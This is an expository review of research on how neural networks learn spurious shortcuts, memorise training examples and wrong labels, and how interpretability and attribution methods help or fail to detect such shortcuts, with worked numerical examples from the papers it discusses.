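A larger model can memorise more of its training data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of model size on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, which is much rarer among the men in the collection than among the women. They used reweighting, which scales the loss on each example so that every combination of class and spurious feature counts equally in training.

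On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. As the researchers widened the network, its training error fell to zero and its average test error improved, but its worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features computed from a fixed, pretrained network. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with only 90 features and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Models large enough to have no training error had worst-group test errors of at least 42.4%.

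In simulations with 3,000 examples, 90% of which fitted the shortcut, the lowest worst-group test error among models too small to fit the training data was 28.5%, while the largest models' error levelled off at around 55%. But size and memorisation were not enough to cause this failure. Larger models no longer did worse when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with uninformative noise, when exceptions were as common as typical examples, or when the spurious feature was sufficiently noisy compared with the core feature.

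Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by comparing how much a classifier would have to memorise. Their core feature is noisy, so a classifier that relied on it would still have to memorise a fixed share of all the training examples, while one that relied on a cleaner spurious feature would have to memorise only the exceptions. When exceptions are rare, relying on the spurious feature needs smaller weights. They prove that if at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, and some conditions on the noise hold, a sufficiently overparameterised linear classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without noise features that allow memorisation, reweighting keeps the error below one quarter in a comparable case.

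Reweighting stops working once a classifier fits every training score exactly, as in the worked example, because the loss is then zero however much weight each example has. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but if a linear classifier can separate the training data, weighted and unweighted training still end up with the same decision boundary.

Subsampling, which discards examples until the groups are the same size, does change the solution. Suppose the worked example keeps its 10 exceptions but only 10 of its 90 typical examples. The background now matches the class half the time, so its contribution is zero. The core contribution is only about 0.17, but that is enough to classify new examples correctly. Sagawa and colleagues found the same benefit on real images. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared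 with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small reweighted network, which used all the data.

Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size. Reweighting worked less well as a remedy in larger models, because they could satisfy the reweighted objective by memorising. These experiments therefore do not show that larger models are worse under ordinary training.

Spare parameters can also encourage shortcuts without reweighting. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that linear regression with enough data and no penalty on large weights learns almost no spurious correlation. But a model with many more random features than training examples behaves like linear regression with such a penalty, even if nobody has added one, and does learn the correlation. The 10,000 noise coordinates in the worked example also act like a penalty, equivalent to adding 100 times the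 squared weights to the sum of squared errors.

The strength of the hidden penalty depends on the model. In the paper's experiments, random-feature models with a strongly curved activation function picked up the spurious correlation without any explicit penalty, while those with a nearly linear one barely picked it up. A two-layer neural network also relied on spurious features in coloured digits and in photographs of boats and trucks when the explicit penalty was close to zero. According to the theory, this reliance comes from the preference for small weights and occurs even if every training label is correct.

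### Signs of memorisation in trained networks

If networks memorise exceptions, self-influence (a training example's effect on the network's prediction for that same example) should be higher for exceptions than for typical examples. Bayat and colleagues found this on the Waterbirds dataset, where birds on mismatched backgrounds had higher scores after ordinary training than birds on their usual backgrounds. Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, made the scores more even and generally lower.

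In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a network that store the exceptions. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and then switched off up to three of its channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across an image), choosing those with the largest weights or the largest effect on the loss. Accuracy on typical training images changed by at most 2.15 percentage points, while accuracy on the exceptions changed by up to 11.96. Accuracy on exceptions in the test set stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these channels had stored something specific to the training images.

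But memorisation explains only a small part of this network's failure. It classified just 47.8% of the landbirds on water correctly in training and 35.7% in testing, so 52 of the 64 points of test error were already present on the training images. The network had not fitted these exceptions exactly, so the mechanism of zero training error doesn't apply directly. It mostly seems to have relied on the background and misclassified the exceptions.

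You and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to give similar internal outputs with and without the selected parts. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by about 17 points for ResNet-50 and 24 for ViT-Small, a small vision transformer. On CelebA the gains were about 11 and 9 points. The procedure also changed the loss function and put extra emphasis on difficult examples, so the gains may not come only from less memorisation. Both networks are small by current standards, and larger pretrained models may behave differently.

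### When wrong labels reverse the line

A network can also memorise wrong labels. In a small regression task, Bayat and colleagues found that this was harmless when the input noise was weak, but when the noise was ten times as strong, the model relied on it so much that it only partly learned the true curve.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, tested whether fitting wrong labels breaks the usual positive link between ID and OOD accuracy. They fine-tuned about 400 ImageNet models to identify objects or land uses, such as wind farms, in satellite images. In 90% of the training images, the class matched a region of the world. They also corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The OOD test images came from a later period and lacked the artificial link between region and class.

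Among models that fitted all the corrupted labels, those with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The correlation was positive among models that fitted clean labels exactly, and positive but weaker among models trained on corrupted labels that did not fit them all. When region was not linked to class, training on corrupted labels left almost no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. The negative correlation therefore required both a spurious feature and an exact fit to wrong labels.

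The comparison between exact and inexact fits is not perfectly controlled, because models that did not fit every label often stopped training earlier, used stronger regularisation or had narrower layers, and any of these could affect OOD accuracy directly. A corruption rate of 0.5 is also much higher than most developers would accept. In a second experiment, on coloured handwritten digits, the link stayed positive at low rates of label noise and turned negative only at higher ones.

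Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a bound for linear classifiers. They divide the inputs into signal features, which determine the class, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. Fitting a wrong label requires weight on nuisance features, because the signal points to the right answer. The distribution shift then moves only the nuisance features. For an input that the classifier assigns to the positive class, the probability that the shift reverses the answer is at least

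1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, and C is the highest score the classifier gives any input before the shift. The average shift opposes the weights with strength γ, and σ limits how much the shift in each feature varies around its average. The result requires C to be no larger than τγk, so that the average shift is strong enough to cancel the score.

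For example, suppose each nuisance weight is 0.1 in size, the highest score is 1, σ is 0.5, and the shift moves every nuisance feature by an average of 0.25 in the harmful direction. The bound then implies an error probability of at least 22% with 50 nuisance features and at least 98.9% with 100. With 100 features, the small shifts in the score add up to 2.5, while the random variation partly cancels out.

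The assumed direction matters a great deal. If the 100 average shifts had random signs, they would typically add up to only about 0.25, and would be as likely to raise the score as lower it. In their simulations, Sanyal and colleagues gave each average shift the opposite sign to the trained classifier's corresponding weight. When they turned the shift away from this worst direction, the link between ID and OOD accuracy gradually became positive again. They argue that a shift can do harm without perfectly opposing the weights, and that real shifts are unlikely to be exactly neutral. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how strongly real shifts oppose the weights that a network uses to store wrong labels.

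The simulations also show that a larger training set can reduce OOD accuracy. They used one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. When 20% of the labels were wrong, adding training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because a larger training set contained more wrong labels and the classifier put weight on more nuisance features to fit them. With clean labels, more data improved both.

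### Memorised details that reappear

A classifier can also memorise a detail that has no general link with the class, which does little harm until the detail appears in new data. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or random specks, to a few training images of one class. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the network's probability for that class by more than a threshold (10 percentage points for a ten-class task).

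Networks learned a strong link between one of the random patterns and the class from only one to three altered images, in training sets of at least 50,000. Accuracy barely changed on ordinary test images but fell significantly when the researchers added the pattern to all of them. This is not overfitting by the definition used so far, because error on new ID data hardly rose. But if a new camera left a similar mark on every photograph, the memorised link could cause a large shift gap.

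Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, connect this kind of memorisation more directly with generalisation. They consider inputs made of a core part and an unrelated background, such as a photograph surrounded by random noise. After training, they show the model only the background from a training image. If the model still tends to give that image's label, it must have memorised which background went with which class.

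They measure this tendency by the covariance between the training label and the model's output on the background alone. Their argument limits it to at most

γ × √(error on new data) × √(variance of the labels),

where the error is the average squared error and γ now measures how similar the background alone is to the full image in the model's internal features. If γ stays the same, reducing the error to a quarter halves the limit. Models that generalise well therefore have less room to memorise irrelevant backgrounds. Bombari and Mondelli prove the results about γ for two simplified models of neural networks, and experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with several ordinary architectures followed the same pattern.

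This is fairly direct evidence that poor generalisation and reliance on accidental features occur together. It covers only backgrounds unrelated to the class, so it does not apply to shortcuts such as water behind waterbirds, which can help on in-distribution data.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Some systems try to limit the damage from a distribution shift through out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs that look unlike the training data. A common method flags any image on which the classifier's highest class probability is low. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested how wrong training labels affect 20 such detectors. They trained 396 image classifiers on clean and noisy labels, and measured the chance that a detector would rate a random image from the training distribution as more familiar than a random image from another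 dataset, which would be 50% if the detector were guessing.

When 9% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, the median score for detecting unfamiliar images fell by over 5%. Most detectors had trouble telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier got wrong. The method based on the highest class probability had a median score of about 50% on that comparison.

This weakness matters more as the classifier's accuracy falls. Suppose a detector scores 90% when it compares unfamiliar images with correctly classified familiar ones, but 50% when it compares them with misclassified ones. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the overall score is 88%. If wrong labels reduce the classifier's accuracy to 70%, the overall score falls to 78%, even though the detector's score on each comparison is unchanged.

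Stopping training early improved detection for almost all the methods, which suggests that the final stage of fitting wrong labels causes some of the harm. But early stopping also tends to improve accuracy when labels are noisy, so part of the benefit may come from having fewer misclassified images. Pretraining did not remove the problem. In ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to recognise bird species or aircraft models, adding wrong labels made the detectors worse at flagging species and models left out of training.

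## Does memorising training examples make a network harder to understand?

Memorisation seems to make small networks harder to understand, mostly by adding exceptions to units that also encode a general rule. It is probably not the main reason large networks are opaque, because networks that generalise well also represent unrelated things in the same units.

### Features that share neurons

A neuron is a single unit of a network that outputs one number. Many neurons in an image classifier respond to several unrelated things, which makes the classifier harder to understand than if each neuron responded to only one thing, such as a dog's snout. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neuron outputs. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not it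 helps to predict the class.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When most features were present in most inputs, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, representing them as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

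Suppose each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the pentagon to a corner, and a feature's reading is how far the current point lies along its arrow. If only feature 1 is present, the readings around the pentagon are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the same step wrongly leaves only feature 2. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret. For example, if feature 1 points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron responds to all five features and the other neuron responds to four.

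A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features can have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Two neurons may then both respond to the same two features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Superposition is not a sign of overfitting either. Elhage and colleagues found it in networks trained on unlimited data, so there was no fixed sample to overfit. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in large language models and uses it to explain why their loss falls steadily as they get wider.

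### Storing examples instead of features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of model on limited data. Each input x had 10,000 features, and each feature was zero with a probability of 99.9%, so a typical input had about ten features present. The model compressed the input into two numbers, h, and tried to rebuild it:

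h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W holds the weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

When the training set was small, the feature directions looked like a messy scatter when plotted, but the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The model had stored each example as if it were a feature. This works because two inputs share a feature only about 1% of the time, so the examples behave like separate features that never occur together. With 5,000 or more examples, the model instead stored five real features as a pentagon and mostly left out the other 9,995. Test error peaked between these two regimes, so double descent occurred even though none of the labels were wrong.

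The memorising model was well organised, but only in terms of its training examples, so someone looking for general features would have missed a pattern that anyone with the training set could see immediately.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the study, found the same regimes, but features appeared only at about 20,000 examples. When Jermyn varied how rare the features were, models began to learn them once each had appeared about ten times in the training set. In another test, one of 30,000 training examples appeared five times, and the model stored it in place of one of the five features. Memorising an example can therefore take up space that the model would otherwise use for a general feature.

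Henighan and colleagues could not work out what models trained on intermediate amounts of data were doing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), which presents its results as preliminary, attributes the confusion to training runs that failed to find the best solution. With better training, models memorised individual examples when the training set had up to about 1,000 examples, and clusters of similar examples when it had between about 1,000 and 500,000. Learning the real features gave the lowest training loss only with larger training sets. When the original models learned features from 5,000 examples, training had apparently missed a memorising solution that fitted the data better.

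The researchers chose this setup to make the effect as extreme as possible, and they expect their account of overfitting to be too simple for real networks.

### From memorising to a rule

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what changes inside such a network.

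Their network learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low at first and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes over the data.

The final network adds numbers by rotation. It represents a and b as angles on a circle, 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

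Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five values of k, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, but a wrong answer is unlikely to score that well on all five. When the researchers removed everything except the key frequencies from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably.

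Nanda and colleagues could then track the rule during training. They measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies, and how well it fitted the training data without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples and did not use the rule. From 1,400 to 9,400, the rule gradually formed while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never generalised.

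During this last phase, the weights also became concentrated on a few frequencies. This is fairly direct evidence that removing memorised content can make a network easier to understand. But only someone who thinks to look at frequencies can understand this network, and the analysis took a lot of manual work for one small network and one task.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes grokking as a competition between two circuits, or parts of a network, one that memorises examples and one that applies the general rule. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are, so weight decay favours the rule once the training set is big enough. In the paper's experiments on the same task, a network with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000 examples to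 generalise almost perfectly. A network with a hidden size of 64 needed only about 3,000, even though it could memorise more.

### Memorising exceptions to a rule

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that small language models trained with some wrong labels do not store them in a look-up table separate from the rule they learn. They trained one model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. The model first learned to add, and for a while it gave the correct answers even to the sums with wrong labels. Later in training it memorised the wrong answers, but it still added new numbers almost perfectly.

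The researchers then read out the answer at each layer, as if that layer were the last. For sums with wrong labels, the second-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. The last layer gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorised one about 100% of the time. The model therefore still computed much of the correct answer before replacing it.

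A second model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" It had to identify the mentor to answer a new question, but needed only to recognise the question to repeat a memorised wrong answer. Yet when the researchers removed the information about the mentor from the model's activations, it also became much less likely to give the memorised answer. The circuits for correct answers appeared to be subsets of the circuits for memorised ones. Switching off any of the components that mattered most for reasoning hurt the memorised answers less than the correct ones, which suggests that the memorised answers were spread over many parts of the model.

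Du and colleagues also looked at individual neurons in the addition model. One neuron responded strongly to sums in certain ranges. After the model memorised the false sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the neuron kept this general pattern, but its output for that sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Such patterns were smooth with clear boundaries before memorisation and noisier afterwards. Memorisation made these neurons harder to describe, because an accurate description now had to include the exceptions.

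Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested much heavier noise by training two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At 80%, the networks answered new sums poorly. But when the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy became almost perfect, which showed that the networks had learned the rule but the memorised labels had obscured it.

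Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by how periodic or how strong their weights were and kept the highest-ranked, but this improved accuracy far less than filtering every neuron. The rule and the look-up could therefore be separated fairly cleanly by frequency but not by neuron. Finding this separation required knowing the form of the rule in advance, and nobody knows that form for a classifier of tumours or birds.

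### Removing what a network has memorised

If memorised content is mixed with general abilities, deleting it may damage those abilities too. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted particular passages into the training data of Pythia language models. They found that reciting these passages relied on the models' general language abilities, and that later versions of a model, which were presumably better, memorised more readily. Methods meant to make a model forget often failed to remove the passages and also made the model worse.

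Results from image classifiers are more encouraging. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, 2023) trained networks on images, 10% of which were wrongly labelled, and switched off neurons until a network changed its answer for a given image. Switching off about five neurons or channels was often enough for a memorised image, fewer than for a correctly labelled one. These neurons were scattered over many layers. When the researchers reset one layer and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, the network usually still gave nearly all the memorised wrong answers, so most single layers were not needed to store them.

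Memorisation can depend on a few neurons in one study and be spread widely in another without contradiction, because changing a few neurons can reverse an answer even if it is also stored elsewhere. If a network still computes the correct answer, as the models of Du and colleagues did, a slight disturbance may be enough to make the network output it.

Maini and colleagues could also choose in advance which neurons would store memorised examples. During training, they kept some neurons active for every image and activated the others only for particular images. Switching off this second group after training reduced accuracy on the wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images from about 100% to 3% and had only a minor effect on the correctly labelled ones. But the correctly labelled images that the network then got wrong were mostly unusual or ambiguous. Such a method may therefore also erase the rare examples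 that are worth memorising according to Feldman's long-tail argument.

Stopping training early does not always work either. It would have worked for the addition model of Du and colleagues, which learned the rule before it memorised examples, but in grokking the network memorises first, so stopping early would leave a network that has only memorised.

Some methods separate out memorisation using directions in weight space instead of neurons. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) measures how sharply the loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. Each memorised example is very sensitive to some direction, but that direction differs between examples, so these directions have little effect on average. Directions that support general abilities have a moderate effect on many examples. The paper also describes a continuum between reciting a passage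 and reasoning from scratch, which makes a clean division between rules and look-up less plausible for modern language models.

### Early experiments on single units

Before most of this work, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) looked for signs of memorisation inside networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they switched off more and more units in trained networks. Networks that had fitted random labels lost training accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. They reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to destroy something important. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and the same CIFAR-10 training data, all with true labels, those that generalised worse also relied more on single units.

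The same study gives a reason to doubt that networks which generalise well are easier to understand. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was by comparing its average output for two groups, the class that produced its highest average output and all the other classes. They divided the difference between the two averages by their sum, so a unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Selective units are easy to describe, but they were no more important than the rest, and in the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.43. Batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the outputs within a network, made networks less dependent on single units and also made those units less selective.

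Later studies qualified these results. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but found that it can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes. If accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common classes falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.04 points. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) changed selectivity directly by adding a term to the loss. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this showed that networks largely don't need selective units and can even do better with fewer of them. Such units may still matter early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing them did more damage then than later.

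### Evidence beyond toy models

*Understanding RL Vision* compares how well networks generalise with how readable people judge their features to be. The networks were trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid obstacles and reach a coin. The researchers varied the number of training levels and rated whether each of eight features in a network consistently picked out the same objects and affected the network's predictions in a sensible way. The table shows averages over two networks and two raters.

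| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed over 99% of their training levels, but those trained on few levels had large generalisation gaps. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took and used irrelevant background objects to tell how far it had got.

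The ratings are rough, since for one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and another rated 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Adding levels also made the training data more varied, which might make features easier to interpret for reasons other than reduced overfitting. The researchers call their hypothesis that diverse data produces interpretable features "highly unproven".

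The evidence for a link between memorisation and opacity is therefore good for small networks on artificial tasks and weak for large classifiers. Even in the small networks, what people could interpret depended on whether they looked at neurons, frequencies or training examples. A better test would be to train the same large classifier on the same images with different amounts of label noise, then have people predict what its units respond to without knowing which version they are seeing.

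## Can explanations reveal a shortcut and help remove it?

Explanations can help confirm a shortcut that a developer already suspects, but they are much less reliable for finding one that nobody has thought of. Developers can also use explanations to repair a classifier, though the repairs that work need some outside knowledge. Training a network to give better-looking explanations may hardly change its decisions.

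### Attribution maps and concepts

An attribution map scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's output, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap. The simplest maps use gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one.

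Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts from the class score and works backwards. Each neuron divides its relevance R among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. Suppose the score for "cancer" is 10, with 6 coming from neuron A and 4 from neuron B. If A got two thirds of its input from a pixel of ink and one third from a pixel of the lesion, it passes 4 back to the ink and 2 to the lesion. The total stays at 10 in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

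A heatmap shows which pixels influenced a model's prediction, but not which property of those pixels mattered. If one hospital's slides are pinker than another's, the colour covers the same pixels as the tissue, so a heatmap can't show which of the two the model used.

Concept methods instead measure how sensitive a network is to a property the developer names. To test for ink, a developer collects images with and without it and trains a linear classifier (a kind of probe) to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The direction v perpendicular to the boundary is called a concept activation vector. The network's sensitivity to ink is ∇f(a) · v, which is how fast the class score f rises as the activations a move in that direction. A popular version, TCAV, reports the fraction of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. The developer has to supply the examples, so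 the method can only test for a shortcut that someone has already thought of.

### Clever Hans classifiers

Researchers use the name Clever Hans for a classifier that succeeds through a shortcut, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Inspecting individual heatmaps is an unreliable way to find such a classifier. If 1% of images contain a telltale mark, someone who inspects heatmaps for 50 random images has about a 60% chance of seeing no marked image.

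Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, therefore computes a map for every image and automatically groups similar maps into clusters. A person then decides whether each cluster reflects a sensible rule. This kind of analysis revealed that one classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. Delzer and Bender demonstrate the idea on handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for images that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

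Delzer and Bender found SpRAy much less reliable when few images contradicted the shortcut. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, with only ten images for each of the rarest combinations of class and spurious feature. SpRAy produced usable labels for five of nine dataset versions. In photographs of celebrities with a faint or bold watermark, only six of the 30 images it assigned to one rare group belonged there. Standard clustering algorithms almost never worked, so the researchers outlined the clusters by eye.

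SpRAy's clusters separated the tissue images by whether a black bar covered part of the picture, rather than by the colour difference between hospitals that the researchers had set up as a shortcut. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so SpRAy may well have found a real shortcut.

### A test with planted shortcuts

The horse classifier is one success, but it doesn't show how often explanations miss a shortcut. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by planting shortcuts. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each experiment they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

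They then checked that the networks used the signal. When they added it to images that a "spurious" network had placed in other classes, the network moved more than 85% of them to the class linked to the signal. A "normal" network moved fewer than 10%. The researchers compared the two kinds of network using four types of attribution map, TCAV and a ranking of the most influential training examples.

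The table shows some of their results for plain gradient maps and the tag. The scores measure visual similarity, where 1 means identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.76 |
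| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, the normal network's maps matched the tag slightly better than the spurious network's. A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it.

The last row covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. The scores are ambiguous. A score of 0.37 counts as weak similarity on their scale, so the maps did differ, but two normal networks trained from different random seeds might differ just as much, and the measure does not account for that.

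TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal either. Both TCAV and the attribution maps were poor at detecting the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. When the network relied on any of the three signals, more of the top-ranked training examples contained that signal, so researchers who knew what to look for could detect it.

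Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants were warned that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. Without a warning, the median rating of the spurious network was 4 when participants saw only its predictions and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but the typical participant still did not reject the network. With a warning, only TCAV lowered the median to 2. People who saw influential training examples gave the normal network a 3 as well, so the examples did not help them distinguish the two networks.

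### Do the explanations contain the information anyway?

People might miss a shortcut because the explanations contain no trace of it, or because the trace is hard to see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the explained network uses a planted shortcut.

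For each of three artefacts (a square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The networks started from different random parameters, so ordinary variation between them could not produce a high score. This addresses the ambiguity in the earlier comparison.

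The lowest average loss this classifier can reach in theory is 1 − D bits, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers did not reach this minimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy, where 50% means guessing. Their results on two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes were as follows.

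| Explanation | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

In the second collection, the shortcut could be detected from heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even for images that lacked the artefact and came from classes unrelated to it. But the researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would reveal the shortcut to a person.

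Cardozo and colleagues also show that the earlier similarity measures can fail to distinguish a useless explanation from an ideal one. They compared ideal heatmaps with pure noise. The similarity score for a user who doesn't know the shortcut was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise. Their own method gave 82% for the ideal heatmaps and 51% for the noise.

Both papers can be right, because Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person would recognise an unfamiliar shortcut, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether shortcuts leave any systematic trace in explanations. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same artefact it had to detect. A developer who could train those networks would already know what to look for. A stronger test would be to train the second classifier on squares and stripes and check whether it detects noise.

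### Testing a whole dataset

Some shortcuts have no visible form. Networks can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan, though doctors can't say reliably how. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, present a statistical test for such cases, called OSCAR. It compares three networks:

- the one under test, which might predict disease partly from sex
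- one that learned to predict the disease from data in which sex and disease are unrelated
- one that learned to predict sex.

OSCAR divides every attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes the median rank of each region over the test set. It then asks whether the network under test and the sex network favour the same regions, beyond what the balanced network explains. If A, B and C are the rankings of the tested, sex and balanced networks, the answer is the partial correlation

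(r_AB − r_AC r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)].

Suppose r_AC is 0.6 and r_BC is 0.5. If r_AB is 0.3, the partial correlation is zero, because the balanced network accounts for all the agreement between the tested network and the sex network. If r_AB is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.72, which suggests that the tested network relies on the same parts of the input as the sex network.

Achara and colleagues studied gender and hair colour in photographs of celebrities, sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and sex and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. With strongly biased training data, the partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Adding more training examples that broke the link lowered the correlation towards zero for chest X-rays and below zero for celebrity photographs. However, a probe could detect gender in the celebrity networks about equally well whether their training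 data were biased or balanced.

To get a p-value, OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often a shuffle gives a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. Neighbouring regions usually have similar scores, and shuffling destroys that pattern, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

A median over the whole dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the comparison for each image and groups images with similar patterns. In one group of celebrity photographs, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, which mostly showed blond men. The groups also helped to find mistakes in new images, where the 20% with the highest predicted risk accounted for far more than 20% of the errors.

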